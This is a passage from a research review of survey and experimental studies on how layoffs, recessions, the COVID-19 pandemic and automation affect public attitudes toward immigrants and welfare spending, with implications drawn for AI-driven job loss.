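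Hopkins and colleagues conclude that people were looking for someone to blame, and that a layoff is especially threatening to those who feel their group is already losing status. Americans believe that white men lost a good deal of status between 1980 and 2020. This explanation could also explain why attitudes did not change when people found work again. A new job ends the competition, but it may pay less than the old one, and it does not undo the insult of having been laid off.

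The evidence against the competition theory is weaker than it looks in the table. The 2012 and 2013 round had 2,264 respondents, so 1.5% would be about 34 people. Once a sample that small is divided by schooling or county, even a fairly large difference could go unnoticed. The evidence for the status theory is also indirect, since nobody asked laid-off people whether they felt they had lost status. Still, the competition theory has failed in experiments, in comparisons between occupations and in a panel, and it does not explain why a layoff should affect white men so much more than anyone else.

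How long the hostility lasts is uncertain. Hopkins and colleagues found that it was strongest while people were still out of work, and they could no longer detect it three rounds later, about 45 months on average. That result depends on the model, because the estimates became too imprecise to show a clear pattern when they compared people with themselves over time instead of with others in the same state. They are more confident that a new job does not remove the hostility.

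By contrast, the increase in job losers' support for welfare spending shrank once they found work. The two results suggest that a short spell of unemployment leaves people with more resentment of migrants than solidarity with the poor. During a long spell, the same person might want both better benefits and fewer migrants, which is close to welfare chauvinism.

Even if everyone knew that software had taken the jobs, people might still turn against migrants. The Americans in the panel turned against unauthorized immigrants although most had never competed with one for work.

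### People who came of age in a recession

Some effects of a recession may last much longer in people who were young at the time. Economists and psychologists often call the years from about 18 to 25 "impressionable", because people that age are starting work and forming political views that they tend to keep. Researchers measure the effect by comparing the opinions, decades later, of generations that entered adulthood in good or bad economic years, sometimes in different regions of the same country.

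*Growing up in a Recession* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2014), the best-known study of this kind, suggested that hard times make people more generous, but The Review of Economic Studies retracted it in January 2023. The paper had reported that people who lived through a recession when young wanted more redistribution, tended to vote for the left and put success in life down to luck more than effort. According to the retraction notice, the results could not be reproduced, probably because of an accidental coding error, and a new analysis of very similar data did not support them.

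In *Revisiting the effect of growing up in a recession*, Bietenbeck and Thiemann (2023) repeated the analysis with two of the original paper's three data sets, added more recent years and then used a different survey. In all of these tests, people who had experienced a recession when young favoured more redistribution. Results for other outcomes were less clear. It is therefore reasonable to think that recessions make young people somewhat keener on redistribution, but there is much less reason to think they also change how people explain success or which party they vote for.

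People who remember being poor might support redistribution because they want the government to help everyone in need, or only people like themselves. *Does growing up in economic hard times increase compassion?* (Cotofan, Dur and Meier, 2024) uses attitudes to immigration to tell these motives apart. If hard times made people kinder in general, they should also make them more willing to admit immigrants, most of whom gain a great deal by moving. If hard times only made people want to protect their own group, they should make them less willing to admit immigrants.

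Meier and colleagues found that people who had entered adulthood in a bad economy were more opposed to immigration for the rest of their lives, in both American and international surveys. The surveys asked whether immigration should rise or fall and whether natives should have priority for jobs in hard times, according to Columbia Business School, where Meier teaches. The comparison controlled for education, income and national events such as a rise in immigration. People from these generations were also more biased against other races and religions, which competition for jobs does not obviously explain.

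Laaker (2024), in *Economic Shocks and the Development of Immigration Attitudes*, found the same lasting hostility in the European Social Survey, but only among people who were young adults when the recession struck. This is consistent with the American panel, in which adults of all ages could react to a layoff but the reaction seemed to fade. Laaker also found tentative signs that recessions affected people's racial and cultural objections to immigration more than their economic ones.

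Recessions may also make people less generous. *Recession experiences during early adulthood shape prosocial attitudes later in life* (Bietenbeck, Sunde and Thiemann, 2025) uses survey answers from about 64,000 people in 74 countries, to questions that earlier experiments had shown to predict how people treat others. Those who had experienced a recession in early adulthood were less inclined to help and cooperate.

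Together, these studies suggest that people want the state to insure them and are less interested in helping strangers. That could produce strong support for an income guarantee that excludes migrants. But this is uncertain because the members of a generation who want more redistribution may not be the ones who want less immigration.

If AI mainly removes entry-level jobs, it will hit people as they enter adulthood. Those who reached adulthood in past recessions usually did find work, even if they earned less for years. Nobody knows what a generation would think of migrants, or of the state, if many of its members never started a career.

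### Britain after 2022

Opinion can turn against migration for reasons other than unemployment. Since 2011, the British Social Attitudes survey has asked the same question about immigration and the economy that Hatton analysed. NatCen counts scores of 7 to 10 as "good" and 0 to 3 as "bad". The share who thought migration was good for the economy fell from 50% in 2022 to 32% in 2025, while the share who thought it was bad rose from 17% to 33%. Answers about Britain's cultural life changed almost identically, with the share who thought migrants enriched it also falling from 50% to 32%.

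Britain had no mass unemployment in these years, but net immigration reached a record level in 2022 and 2023, and growing numbers of people crossed the Channel in small boats to claim asylum. These arrivals are the more obvious explanation, which fits Hatton's finding that opinion turns more negative as the immigrant share of the population grows. But prices also rose much faster than usual, and many households became poorer without anyone losing a job. The British figures don't rule out that this also had some effect.

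NatCen's switch to mainly online interviews in 2020 complicates these figures less than the British figures on welfare. Between 2019 and 2021, the share with a favourable view of the economic effect of migration rose from 47% to 50%, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 14% to 20%. People may have been more willing to give extreme answers online, but the balance of opinion hardly moved. The large fall came later, when the method was the same each year.

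Opinion had been more hostile in 2011, when unemployment was 8%. Only 21% thought migration was good for the economy, and 42% thought it was bad. The favourable share had risen to 47% by 2017, as unemployment fell. The reversal after 2022 makes it much harder to argue that British views of migrants follow the job market, as the figures for 2011 to 2017 alone might suggest. Views also continued to improve after the 2016 vote to leave the European Union, although immigration had been a central issue in the campaign.

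Views on migration now differ by party far more than they did in 2011. That year, 46% of supporters of the Conservatives or parties further to the right thought migration was bad for the economy, compared with 34% of Labour and Liberal Democrat supporters. In 2025 the figures were 57% for the right, where Reform UK had become a major party, and 13% for the left, which by then included the Greens. Some of this gap must come from people choosing a party that already shared their views. Even so, a future economic shock would reach two groups of voters who start from very different positions and listen to different politicians.

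### Votes and violence

Voting for a party that promises to remove migrants might harm them directly, while telling an interviewer that they are bad for the country does not. It seems to take time for an economic shock to lead people to vote this way.

Ciobanu and Di Leo (2024), in *The Political Impact of Job Destruction Announcements*, matched British Election Study interviews from 2014 to 2020 with news of large local job losses, usually at least 100 jobs. They measured the immediate effect using announcements that happened to come while interviews were under way, and the later effect by comparing how views changed in places that had and had not yet had such news. At first, people became more worried about the economy but not about immigration, and support for the populist radical right may even have fallen. Concern about immigration and the appeal of the populist radical right grew only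 later.

Their explanation depends on what politicians do between the announcement of a factory closure and the layoffs' effects on the town. Just after the announcement, people argue about jobs and benefits, and voters tend to trust the established parties on those subjects. Radical right parties have little credibility on them, so they try to move the argument to immigration, for instance by accusing migrants of abusing the welfare system. By the time the layoffs have emptied the high street, more voters may be open to that message.

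This delay seems to conflict with the American panel, in which hostility was strongest soon after a job loss. The results probably differ because the studies measured different people at different times. The American interviews were about 15 months apart on average, so a "recent" layoff could be more than a year old. The British study mostly measured the reactions of neighbours who still had jobs, and began with the announcement, before anyone had left work.

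Several other studies link economic shocks to votes for the radical right. Ciobanu and Di Leo cite Dehdari (2022), who linked layoff notices between 2007 and 2010 to gains for the Sweden Democrats, and Colantone and Stanig (2018), who found that nationalist parties did better in parts of Western Europe that faced more competition from Chinese imports. Cuts to public spending may have similar effects. Fetzer (2019) found that austerity in Britain increased the vote for the UK Independence Party and contributed to the Brexit referendum result. Baccini and Sattler (2024) found that austerity helped the radical right in economically vulnerable regions of Europe.

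These designs are good at ruling out coincidence but less good at showing what caused the vote. Ciobanu and Di Leo point out that one study measured Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007 and a vote in 2016. Parties and newspapers had years to tell voters whom to blame, so the estimate includes the effect of what they said. The same imports might have had a different result if other politicians had offered a better explanation.

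Hatton doubts that the recession helped the far right by turning people against immigrants. Fewer Europeans named immigration as an important issue in the depths of the slump, and he thinks growing hostility to the European Union better explains the far right's gains. His later paper, *Public Opinion on Immigration in Europe*, found that the amount of immigration people want and the importance they give the issue change at different times and for different reasons. A party can therefore gain votes from people whose views of migrants have not changed, if the issue becomes more important to them.

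The kind of crisis may matter too. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) compared elections in 20 rich democracies since 1870 and found that far-right parties gained after financial crises but not after ordinary recessions. If that pattern holds, layoffs that follow a collapse in AI companies' share prices could be more politically dangerous than the same number spread over several calm years.

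The evidence on violence is more mixed. In *From Lynching to Gay Bashing* (1998), Green, Glaser and Rich re-examined psychologists' long-held belief that lynchings in the American South rose when the economy was bad. The link did not hold up when they extended the figures through the Great Depression, and they found little connection between economic conditions and monthly hate crimes in New York City. In Germany, by contrast, Falk, Kuhn and Zweimüller found in *Unemployment and Right-Wing Extremist Crime* (2011) that states recorded more far-right crimes when unemployment was higher, though the link was weaker for violent offences than for non-violent ones. Unemployment may lead to attacks mainly where organised groups are ready to exploit it, but two studies of such different places cannot establish that.

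During an AI transition, governments could turn some voters against immigration whether they raise spending or cut it. Hatton's results suggest that voters view immigration less favorably as benefit spending rises, while the studies of austerity suggest that cuts to public spending lead some voters to support parties that campaign against migrants. These may be different voters, with taxpayers resenting the cost of benefits and people in poorer places resenting the cuts.

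## Did mass job loss in the pandemic bring lasting solidarity?

In the spring of 2020, governments shut much of the economy to slow the spread of COVID-19, and millions of people lost work within weeks. The pandemic is the closest thing so far to a test of how the public responds when many people suddenly lose their jobs through no fault of their own. If people dislike supporting the unemployed mainly because they blame them for being out of work, the pandemic should have made the public more generous.

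*Solidarity in a crisis?* (de Vries, Baumberg Geiger and colleagues, 2021) sets out several reasons researchers had to expect lasting solidarity in Britain. Neighbours formed groups to help one another, and commentators recalled the wartime Beveridge Report of 1942, which laid the foundations of the British welfare state. Nobody could easily blame a waiter for losing his job when the government had closed the restaurant. Many people claimed benefits for the first time, and many others had friends or relatives who did. The government also raised Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, by £20 a week and relaxed its conditions, and benefits are usually harder to take away than to extend.

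But public spending and debt also rose steeply. Worry about public finances should have reduced support for further spending, and so should the thermostatic response, which is the public's tendency to want smaller increases after spending has risen.

### British opinion barely moved

*Welfare attitudes in a crisis* (De Vries, Baumberg Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tracked British opinion through 21 surveys by the polling company YouGov, about eight weeks apart, from June 2019 to July 2022. YouGov ran every survey online, so a change of method cannot explain the results. The table gives the share of respondents who held each of two harsh views.

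| Period | Half or fewer claimants deserve help | Benefits are too high |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 33% | 18% |
| First lockdown, March to June 2020 | 31% | 15% |
| Summer 2020 | 35% | 17% |
| Second wave, October 2020 to March 2021 | 31% | 15% |
| May 2021 to July 2022 | 32% | 16% |

Harsh views became slightly less common during the first lockdown and rebounded as soon as it eased. After the second wave they stayed 1.5 to 2 percentage points below their old level. By comparison, the share who thought benefits were too high had fallen from 37% in 2013 to 18% just before the pandemic, without any emergency. Some of the small changes may not be due to the pandemic, since attitudes softened by about as much around Christmas and again in early 2022, when there was no lockdown.

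The YouGov questions probably understate the change in views of the unemployed. De Vries and Baumberg Geiger report that net support for spending more on unemployed people rose from −17 in 2017 to −6 in 2021. It rose from −3 to +19 among supporters of left-wing parties, but only from −36 to −33 among supporters of right-wing parties. But in the YouGov surveys, Conservative voters reacted more strongly to the first lockdown than Labour voters. Few Labour voters had thought benefits were too high before the lockdown, so few could change their answer to that question, but they could still ask for more spending.

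### A separate category of claimant

In May and June 2021, de Vries and colleagues asked about 3,400 people to compare those who had claimed benefits during the pandemic with those who had claimed before it. 51% thought the pandemic claimants were more likely to be in need and deserving of help, and only 7% thought they were less likely. About 5% said at least half of the people who lost their jobs in the pandemic were to blame for losing them, compared with 21% for people who had lost their jobs earlier. 14% said at least half of the pandemic group were to blame for failing to find a new job, compared with 32% for the earlier group.

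Asking people to compare two groups may encourage them to exaggerate the difference, so the survey also included an experiment. Each respondent read about one invented claimant, John or Liz, who had lost a job in April of either 2019 or 2020 and was still out of work that July. Among those given the 2020 version, 78% said the claimant was not at all to blame for still being out of work, compared with 59% of those given the 2019 version.

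De Vries and colleagues call this pattern "COVID exceptionalism". People saw the new claimants as a separate group, so their sympathy did not extend to claimants in general. When respondents described the difference in their own words, 35% of those who gave an answer said pandemic claimants had less control over their situation, while 36% saw no difference. Some described pandemic claimants as hard-working people who would soon be back in a job, and earlier claimants as people who had never wanted one. De Vries and colleagues cite Erler (2012), who found that American newspapers drew a similar contrast between the "newly poor" and people who had been poor all along during the financial crisis.

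Overall opinion may have hardly changed because people saw pandemic claimants as an exception. In the 2021 report, respondents who blamed pre-pandemic claimants were 28 points more likely to think that benefits were too high, compared with only 15 points for those who blamed pandemic claimants. When asked about "benefits", people seem to think mostly of the claimants they pictured before the pandemic.

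This is good evidence that people saw the two groups differently. It is weaker evidence that the distinction kept overall opinion from becoming more sympathetic, since someone who already dislikes welfare spending may blame claimants for that reason. Sympathy may also have spread, only for worry about the cost to cancel it out. De Vries and colleagues doubt this, because the cost of benefits should not affect how many claimants people consider deserving, and that number barely changed either. This is a fair point, but the question also covered disability benefits and top-ups for low pay, so even great sympathy for the newly unemployed might not have changed the answers much.

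The experiment's result also has a simpler explanation. Jobs were scarce in July 2020, so a respondent could have blamed John less without thinking he was a better person than a claimant in 2019. Dutch and Australian surveys had already suggested that people blame the unemployed less when unemployment is high. This kind of sympathy would fade as vacancies returned.

In the same survey, 71% of respondents said both groups should receive the same amount, and only 9% wanted more for pandemic claimants. The £20 increase in Universal Credit had 63% support, and 50% wanted to make it permanent, although only 32% of people in the YouGov tracker said benefits were too low. People seem more willing to support a more generous benefit when they see it as a response to a particular emergency.

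### How disabled and unemployed people traded places

British sympathy for the unemployed did not last. NatCen has regularly asked people which of five kinds of benefit should be the first and second priorities for extra spending. The table shows NatCen's figures for first choices and de Vries and Baumberg Geiger's figures for first and second choices combined.

| Priority for extra spending | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 |
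|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people: first choice | 7% | 13% | 3% |
| Unemployed people: first or second choice | 16% | 24% | 9% |
| Disabled people: first choice | 33% | 21% | 30% |
| Disabled people: first or second choice | 63% | 52% | 63% |

De Vries and Baumberg Geiger see unemployed and disabled claimants as competitors for government spending on people out of work. In 2020, politicians and the media talked mainly about healthy people who had lost their jobs. The 2025 survey came shortly after the government tried and failed to cut disability benefits, which may have made people more protective of disabled claimants.

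The question exaggerates the rivalry between groups, because anyone who picks the unemployed has to leave out another group. But a similar pattern appeared when people judged each group separately. Between 2017 and 2021, net support for more spending on the unemployed rose by 12 points, while net support for more spending on disabled people who cannot work fell by 12. Support for spending on pensioners, carers and parents also fell, though by less, so competition with the unemployed could explain only part of the fall for disabled people.

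By 2025, respondents to NatCen's survey gave the unemployed a lower priority relative to other claimants than before the pandemic. NatCen's move online makes the comparison with 2018 less certain, but it used the same method in 2020 and 2025. The wider turn against welfare spending in those years cannot fully explain the fall, because respondents were asked which group should come first, not how much to spend.

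### Keeping a job or losing it

Many European governments paid firms to keep workers on the payroll even when there was little or no work for them. *COVID-19 Labor Market Protection and Support for the Welfare State* (Zola, Naumann and Marzec, 2025) tested whether these job retention schemes affected people's views differently from losing a job. Its best evidence is a German panel study, which asked people in January 2020, July 2020 and January 2021 how far the state should be responsible for giving the unemployed a decent standard of living.

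Among Germans who worked throughout, average support had risen by 0.46 points on a 0-to-10 scale by July 2020. By January 2021, it was only 0.17 points above its starting level. The table shows how much larger the increase was among everyone else.

| Experience during the year | Extra rise in support | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a job and still out of work | 0.96 | Yes |
| Lost a job and found work | 0.41 | No |
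| Still on a retention scheme | 0.40 | Yes |
| Back at work after a retention scheme | 0.10 | No |

Losing a job apparently changed people's views more than being paid to stay at home. But only about 2% of the sample, a few dozen people, had lost a job and not found another. The effect of still being on a retention scheme was also no longer clear when Zola and colleagues weighted the sample to make it more representative.

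Both groups of Germans had less work and less income, so Zola and colleagues argue that something other than money must explain the difference. It could be fear of future hardship, or getting to know other unemployed people. People on the schemes became more worried about losing their jobs than people who worked throughout, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results. The argument is weaker for Britain. Its retention scheme, furlough, replaced 80% of wages up to a limit, while a single adult on Universal Credit had a standard allowance of £94 a week, even after the increase.

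Surveys from France, Italy and Britain, which compared different people at one point in 2020, fit the German pattern. Unemployed people supported benefits more or blamed the unemployed less than people in work did, although the difference was unclear on one of the two French questions. People on retention schemes did not clearly differ from people in work in any of the three countries. British workers on furlough were, if anything, slightly more likely than people in work to think that the unemployed could find a job if they really wanted one. Furlough ran outside the benefits system, so many furloughed workers may not have felt they had anything in common with claimants.

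Retention schemes may therefore have kept public opinion stable by sparing people the experience of unemployment, though the effect on national opinion would have been small. Up to a fifth of the German labour force had applied for the scheme by the end of April 2020. If all of them had lost their jobs instead, and reacted like the Germans who were still out of work, average support would have risen by only about 0.1 points more.

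Self-interest is clearer among the self-employed, who usually want the state to stay out of the economy. Bonoli, Fossati and colleagues found in *Sometimes needs change minds* (2022) that most people in Switzerland supported financial help for the self-employed during the lockdowns. The self-employed were the strongest supporters of the most generous kinds, such as payments they would not have to return. Margalit found a similar shift among American Republicans who lost their jobs.

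The United States relied more on temporary extra payments to people who had lost their jobs, but there is little good evidence of how this affected American attitudes. *A wave of support?* (Van Hootegem and Laenen, 2022) describes an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues in which Americans expressed more solidarity after a reminder of the pandemic. It also describes a study by Nettle and colleagues in which Americans and Britons said they supported a basic income more during the pandemic than they would in normal times. Van Hootegem and Laenen point out that neither method measures what people thought before the crisis. Similar reminders in Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain made people less willing to pay higher taxes for unemployment benefits.

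People may also believe that a crisis has changed them more than it has. *COVID-19 may have increased global support for universal health coverage* reports a survey conducted in several countries in February 2021. Respondents said the pandemic had made them more favourable to government help for the unemployed, by an average of 0.88 on a scale from −3 to +3, and reported larger changes in their support for helping the old and the sick. Studies that asked the same question before and during the pandemic mostly found much smaller changes. The 2023 paper by de Vries and colleagues lists seven such studies from Europe, and the most positive result was a small rise in Swedish support for unemployment benefits.

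### What carries over to AI

Everyone in Britain knew why people were losing their jobs in April 2020, because the prime minister had told the country to stay at home. Job losses from AI have no such starting date, and an employer may not say, or even know, how many of its layoffs are due to software. In the British experiment, half of the respondents read that John's or Liz's employer had gone bust, but this did not clearly reduce blame or bring views of 2019 claimants closer to views of 2020 claimants. This suggests that the lack of a shared event could matter, because people may give less weight to one person's good reason for losing a job than to an event everyone has lived through.

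That result is less discouraging for displaced workers than it looks. Respondents were judging why the claimant was still out of work three months later, and a bankruptcy explains only why the job ended. Beliefs about whether other jobs are available may matter more than beliefs about the layoff.

Pandemic claimants also benefited from being expected to return to work soon. People displaced by AI may have no such prospect, and retention schemes would be of limited use because they are designed for jobs that will come back. But more people would lose a job and stay out of work, and among Germans, support for the unemployed rose most in that group. Lasting displacement could therefore make people who lose their jobs more supportive of benefits while reducing sympathy among those who keep theirs.

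The German panel suggests that this sympathy can fade quickly. Zola and colleagues think support fell back among people who kept working because they felt less at risk as the crisis went on. But these people were almost as worried about losing their jobs in January 2021 as in July 2020, even though most of the rise in their support had disappeared. They may instead have got used to the emergency. AI is likely to reach different occupations at different times, so many workers may never feel they are facing the same crisis as people who have already lost their jobs.

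## Are people who lose work to machines judged differently?

Losing a job to a machine looks like pure bad luck, much like losing one to a lockdown. If the public sees it this way, support for helping displaced workers who claim benefits should be almost universal. Researchers have tested this since the late 2010s, mainly by asking people about hypothetical workers, usually ones replaced by robots.

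### Blameless, but so are many others

Americans seem to excuse people who lose work to technology, but they excuse people who lose it to foreign workers just as readily. In *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022) told a nationally representative sample about a worker who had lost a job, and randomly varied whether it had gone to technology, a foreign worker or another American. Respondents thought the worker was less at fault if the job had gone to technology or a foreign worker than if it had gone to another American.

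People may assume that a worker who loses a job to a compatriot was worse at it, but not assume this when the job goes to a machine or to cheap labour abroad. Werfel and colleagues also report that whether respondents think workers are at fault for losing their jobs helps explain support for unemployment benefits. That link is less certain, because the experiment randomised who took the job, not how much respondents blamed the worker.

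Gallego, Kuo and Manzano (2023), in *Automation versus openness*, compared a wider range of causes of job loss by surveying 3,100 people in the Spanish workforce in late 2018. In one test, a conjoint experiment, each respondent sees two invented people and picks one. A computer chooses every feature of both people at random, so over thousands of choices, the workers who lost their jobs to robots are about as old, as educated and as well paid as those who lost them for other reasons. If respondents still pick one group more often, the reason for the job loss must explain it.

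In this case both people were unemployed, and respondents chose which of them should have priority for a guaranteed income, described as a monthly benefit with no time limit for people on low incomes. The workers differed in gender, age, education, income and why they had lost their jobs. The seven possible reasons were illness, low productivity, new technology such as robots and software, production moving to China, production moving to Portugal, competition from foreign products, and bad management.

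Respondents in Spain were about 20 percentage points more likely to pick a worker who had lost a job to technology than one who had lost it through low productivity. Being middle-aged instead of young gave a worker a similar advantage. But losing a job to offshoring, foreign competition or bad management raised a worker's chances about as much as losing it to technology, and losing it to illness raised them most. People there evidently distinguish workers who caused their own job loss from those who did not, and pay little attention to the particular outside cause.

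A conjoint experiment of this kind shows who respondents think should come first, but not whether they want to pay for the scheme at all. The same survey came closer to that question with a short story about a company in Spain that dismisses almost all its workers and moves production elsewhere. Each respondent read one of six versions, which varied the new site (another region of Spain, Portugal or China) and whether new workers or robots would do the work there.

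About 57% of respondents wanted the government to compensate the dismissed workers, and about 79% wanted it to offer them training. Neither figure clearly varied between versions. Support for having the government stop the company did vary, from 48% when the jobs went to workers elsewhere in Spain to 55% when they went to workers in Portugal and 57% when they went to workers in China. When robots took the jobs, this support was not clearly different from the 48%, even if the robots were in China, so respondents apparently objected more to foreign workers than to foreign factories.

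Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found that Americans were similarly indifferent to the cause of job losses. She gave 2,977 of them a news story about a food manufacturer that was laying off a fifth of its workforce. Some versions said that machines would take over part of the production, while the control version gave no cause. This comparison is better than those in some earlier experiments, where the control group read about no job losses, so any effect could have come from the layoffs rather than the machines.

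About three quarters of the control group supported financial assistance for displaced workers, and about as many supported retraining. Naming automation changed support for these policies by only 0.002 standard deviations. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations, so the study would probably have detected a large effect.

Part of the explanation may be that people do not think automation is unfair. In the control group, 36% agreed that firms are justified in replacing people with robots, and agreement was four percentage points higher among respondents who read that machines were the cause. Those respondents were also more worried about technology's effect on American jobs in general, but not about its effect on their own.

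Judgements of fairness are easier to shift than views on policy. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (2024), Magistro, Loewen and colleagues told about 8,000 people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States about a firm introducing labour-saving technology. Those who read about benefits as well as costs thought the decision was fairer than those who read only about lost jobs and wages. Lower prices had the largest effect, with respondents much more likely to call automation fair if the firm's products became 20% or 50% cheaper. But none of this information changed which policies they supported.

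If AI makes many things cheaper, the public may forgive companies that lay people off. On this evidence, that would not reduce support for helping those workers, since the two judgements seem fairly separate. But nobody in these surveys had to pay the higher taxes that large-scale help would require.

Political rhetoric may change attitudes where plain information does not. In a British experiment by Jeffrey (2021), which Magistro and colleagues describe, respondents read politicised rhetoric about automation and inequality. It made them more likely to consider the resulting inequality unfair, which raised their support for redistribution. Ladreit counts the experiment among those that found only limited demand for compensation. According to Gallego and colleagues, although the rhetoric was about machines, it also made people in low-income households more supportive of protectionist measures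 such as immigration restrictions.

### Who takes the blame

People can see a laid-off worker as blameless without blaming the technology that replaced them. In an American experiment by Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), most stories about job losses increased demand for trade protection, including a story in which new technology was the cause. According to Gallego and colleagues' summary of the results, the increase was greatest when jobs had gone to a developing country. In that case, demand for protection rose many times more than demand for financial help.

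People respond differently to a job loss depending on whether they attribute it to trade or to technology. Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, concluded that public debate in the United States in 2018 mostly blamed trade for the loss of manufacturing jobs. In two experiments, she varied which cause people read about. The cause affected their support for international trade, how strongly they felt about the job loss, and whether they believed tariffs could bring jobs back. Even a single job loss attributed to trade gave white Americans a stronger sense of national superiority.

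The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) reports that, in three experiments by Baobao Zhang, telling people about workplace automation did not reduce their opposition to globalisation or raise their support for policies to prepare workers for new technology. Mutz's results suggest that hostility might fall if people knew how many jobs machines take, but Zhang's experiments tested this more directly. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) adds that people kept their anti-immigration views even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the bigger threat to jobs.

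The two sets of findings are compatible. Mutz compared people who had read different explanations of a job loss, so her results could arise because blaming trade makes people angrier rather than because blaming machines calms them. Zhang's respondents had heard years of political argument about trade and immigration, and reading a few paragraphs about robots did not undo its effect.

Some people may blame foreigners for harm caused by automation. Wu (2021), cited by Ladreit, matched Americans' descriptions of their jobs in a 2016 election survey to estimates of how easily computers could do each job. People whose jobs were easier to automate were more opposed to immigration and free trade agreements, even after adjusting for education, income, party and nationalism. The pattern also held among workers such as teachers and restaurant servers, who face hardly any competition from imports and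 so have little economic reason to oppose trade.

Only three of the 3,650 answers those Americans gave about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. That fits Wu's theory of misplaced blame, but people who rarely think about automation may not be anxious about it either. Jobs that computers can easily do also differ from other jobs in many ways, any of which could explain the hostility.

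Ladreit looked for misplaced blame among people who said they had lost a job to a robot. In the control group, these people were 0.42 standard deviations more supportive of restricting immigration than other respondents. Among people who read that machines had caused the layoffs in the story, the gap was 0.16 and no longer statistically significant. Ladreit takes this as evidence that misperceptions partly drive hostility to trade and immigration.

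That conclusion is stronger than her figures support. Both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between 0.42 and 0.16 could be chance. These respondents had also said that a robot took their job, so they can hardly have been mistaken about their own case. Among respondents who said they had lost a job to a foreign worker, the gap did not shrink in the same comparison (0.25 and 0.26).

People who worry about automation often also dislike immigrants. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, report 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Seven of the studies used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017 and found that people who thought automation was more harmful to workers also viewed immigrants more negatively. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We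 Talk About It?* notes that the link remained after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and for worries about other threats to employment, such as inflation and offshoring.

In their last study, participants imagined a company that needed to cut costs and decided what percentage of each kind of worker it should lay off. Those who read that the company would automate tasks chose to lay off a larger percentage of immigrants than those who read that it would restructure. This is more troubling than a change in opinion, because participants were choosing who should bear the loss. It differs from Ladreit's result, where mentioning automation did not increase support for immigration restrictions. One possible reason is that her respondents could support help for everybody, while participants in the layoff study had to decide who would lose their jobs.

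### Could robots bring people together?

Some psychologists have argued that machines could make people less hostile to one another. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) start from the well-established finding that people treat members of their own group better, and that the boundaries of the group can move. A Christian and a Muslim, for example, have far more in common with each other than with a robot. Thinking more about robots may therefore lead people to see all humans as one group, an outlook that Jackson and colleagues call panhumanism.

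In the first of Jackson and colleagues' six studies, 181 Americans said how anxious various groups made them. Those who were more anxious about robots were somewhat less anxious about immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found the opposite in much larger surveys. The negative link may be partly due to the method, because Jackson and colleagues subtracted each person's average answer from that person's scores before running their regressions. This can create a negative link by itself, since a high score for robots raises the person's average and so lowers their adjusted scores for all the other groups.

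In their second study, half of the 323 participants read that robots were taking over more and more human jobs, and half read that this was largely a myth. When asked which of four groups they would refuse to live near, readers of the first article named 0.38 groups on average, and readers of the second named 0.59. Readers of the first article were also less likely to say that such groups made them anxious. Both differences were small and only just statistically significant, and the difference on a third measure of prejudice was not significant. No participants read a neutral article, so it is also possible that the second article increased prejudice.

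The later studies used subtler reminders of robots. Jackson and colleagues report that the reminders made people more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders and relatives, and led them to divide wages more equally between their own group and others in an economic simulation. They preregistered the first of these studies, which makes a chance finding less likely. But the effects are small and need direct replication by other teams, and no such replication seems to have been published.

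Related research gives the idea little support. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes experiments led by Hye-young Kim in which people became more likely to mistreat other humans when AI seemed more humanlike. If the panhuman effect depends on robots being obviously unlike us, it may be weaker for a chatbot that jokes and sympathises than for a robot arm.

Jackson and colleagues themselves found more prejudice in the countries that were automating fastest. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, they think the outcome depends on how people experience automation. When a robot visibly takes over someone's work, the people it threatens may unite. If firms instead stop replacing workers who leave, people face more competition for jobs without seeing why, and may become hostile to each other.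 AI could easily reduce jobs in this second way, since a company can shrink an office for years without dismissing anyone.

### Industrial robots and the radical right

Evidence of a backlash is clearer in studies of how people voted than in the experiments. These studies typically estimate how exposed each voter's occupation or region is to automation and test whether more exposed voters support different parties. Im and colleagues (2019) found that workers at greater risk from automation were more likely to support radical right parties in 11 Western European countries. Frey and colleagues (2018) linked exposure to robots to a shift towards Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential election.

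Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) also found that exposure to automation increased support for the radical right. Ladreit notes that they found a significantly smaller increase for the radical left. Self-interest alone doesn't easily explain this difference, because left-wing parties usually promise more to people without work. The radical right's promises concern migrants and trade. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Jobs at risk?* reports that Kaihovaara and Im found automation risk to be far more closely related to views of migrants than offshoring risk was.

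All these votes took place before 2020, and the technology was mostly industrial robots and office computers. The affected voters had usually not lost their jobs. Magistro and colleagues cite Kurer and Gallego (2019), who found that many people in routine work kept their jobs until early retirement. Routine jobs disappeared mainly because more people left them and fewer entered them, and less because of layoffs. The voting studies are therefore better evidence about people in shrinking occupations than about people without work.

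Automation also benefits some workers and can change how they vote. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) studied Britain from 1997 to 2017 and found that new technology benefited workers with a middle or high level of education and slightly harmed those with little. Those who benefited became more likely to vote, and to vote for the governing party. In Germany, Schöll and Kurer (2024) found that regions with many robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained jobs in services and skilled office work, where workers tend to support mainstream parties. They suggest that the effect of these gains outweighed that of the manufacturing losses.

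That balance depended on new jobs. In a jobless boom, fewer people would move into better work, and those most at risk could include the educated office workers who used to gain from technology. The group that steadied politics during earlier automation might be much smaller, or its members might also be looking for someone to blame.

### Why benefits did not prevent a backlash

Voters exposed to automation in Western Europe moved towards the radical right, even though their countries have some of the most generous benefits in the world. Gingrich (2019) and Milner (2021) found little sign that government compensation held back support for populist parties. If these voters had mainly feared losing income, a good safety net should have reassured them. There are several explanations, with different implications for an income guarantee.

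| Explanation | Why benefits would fail | What would count against it |
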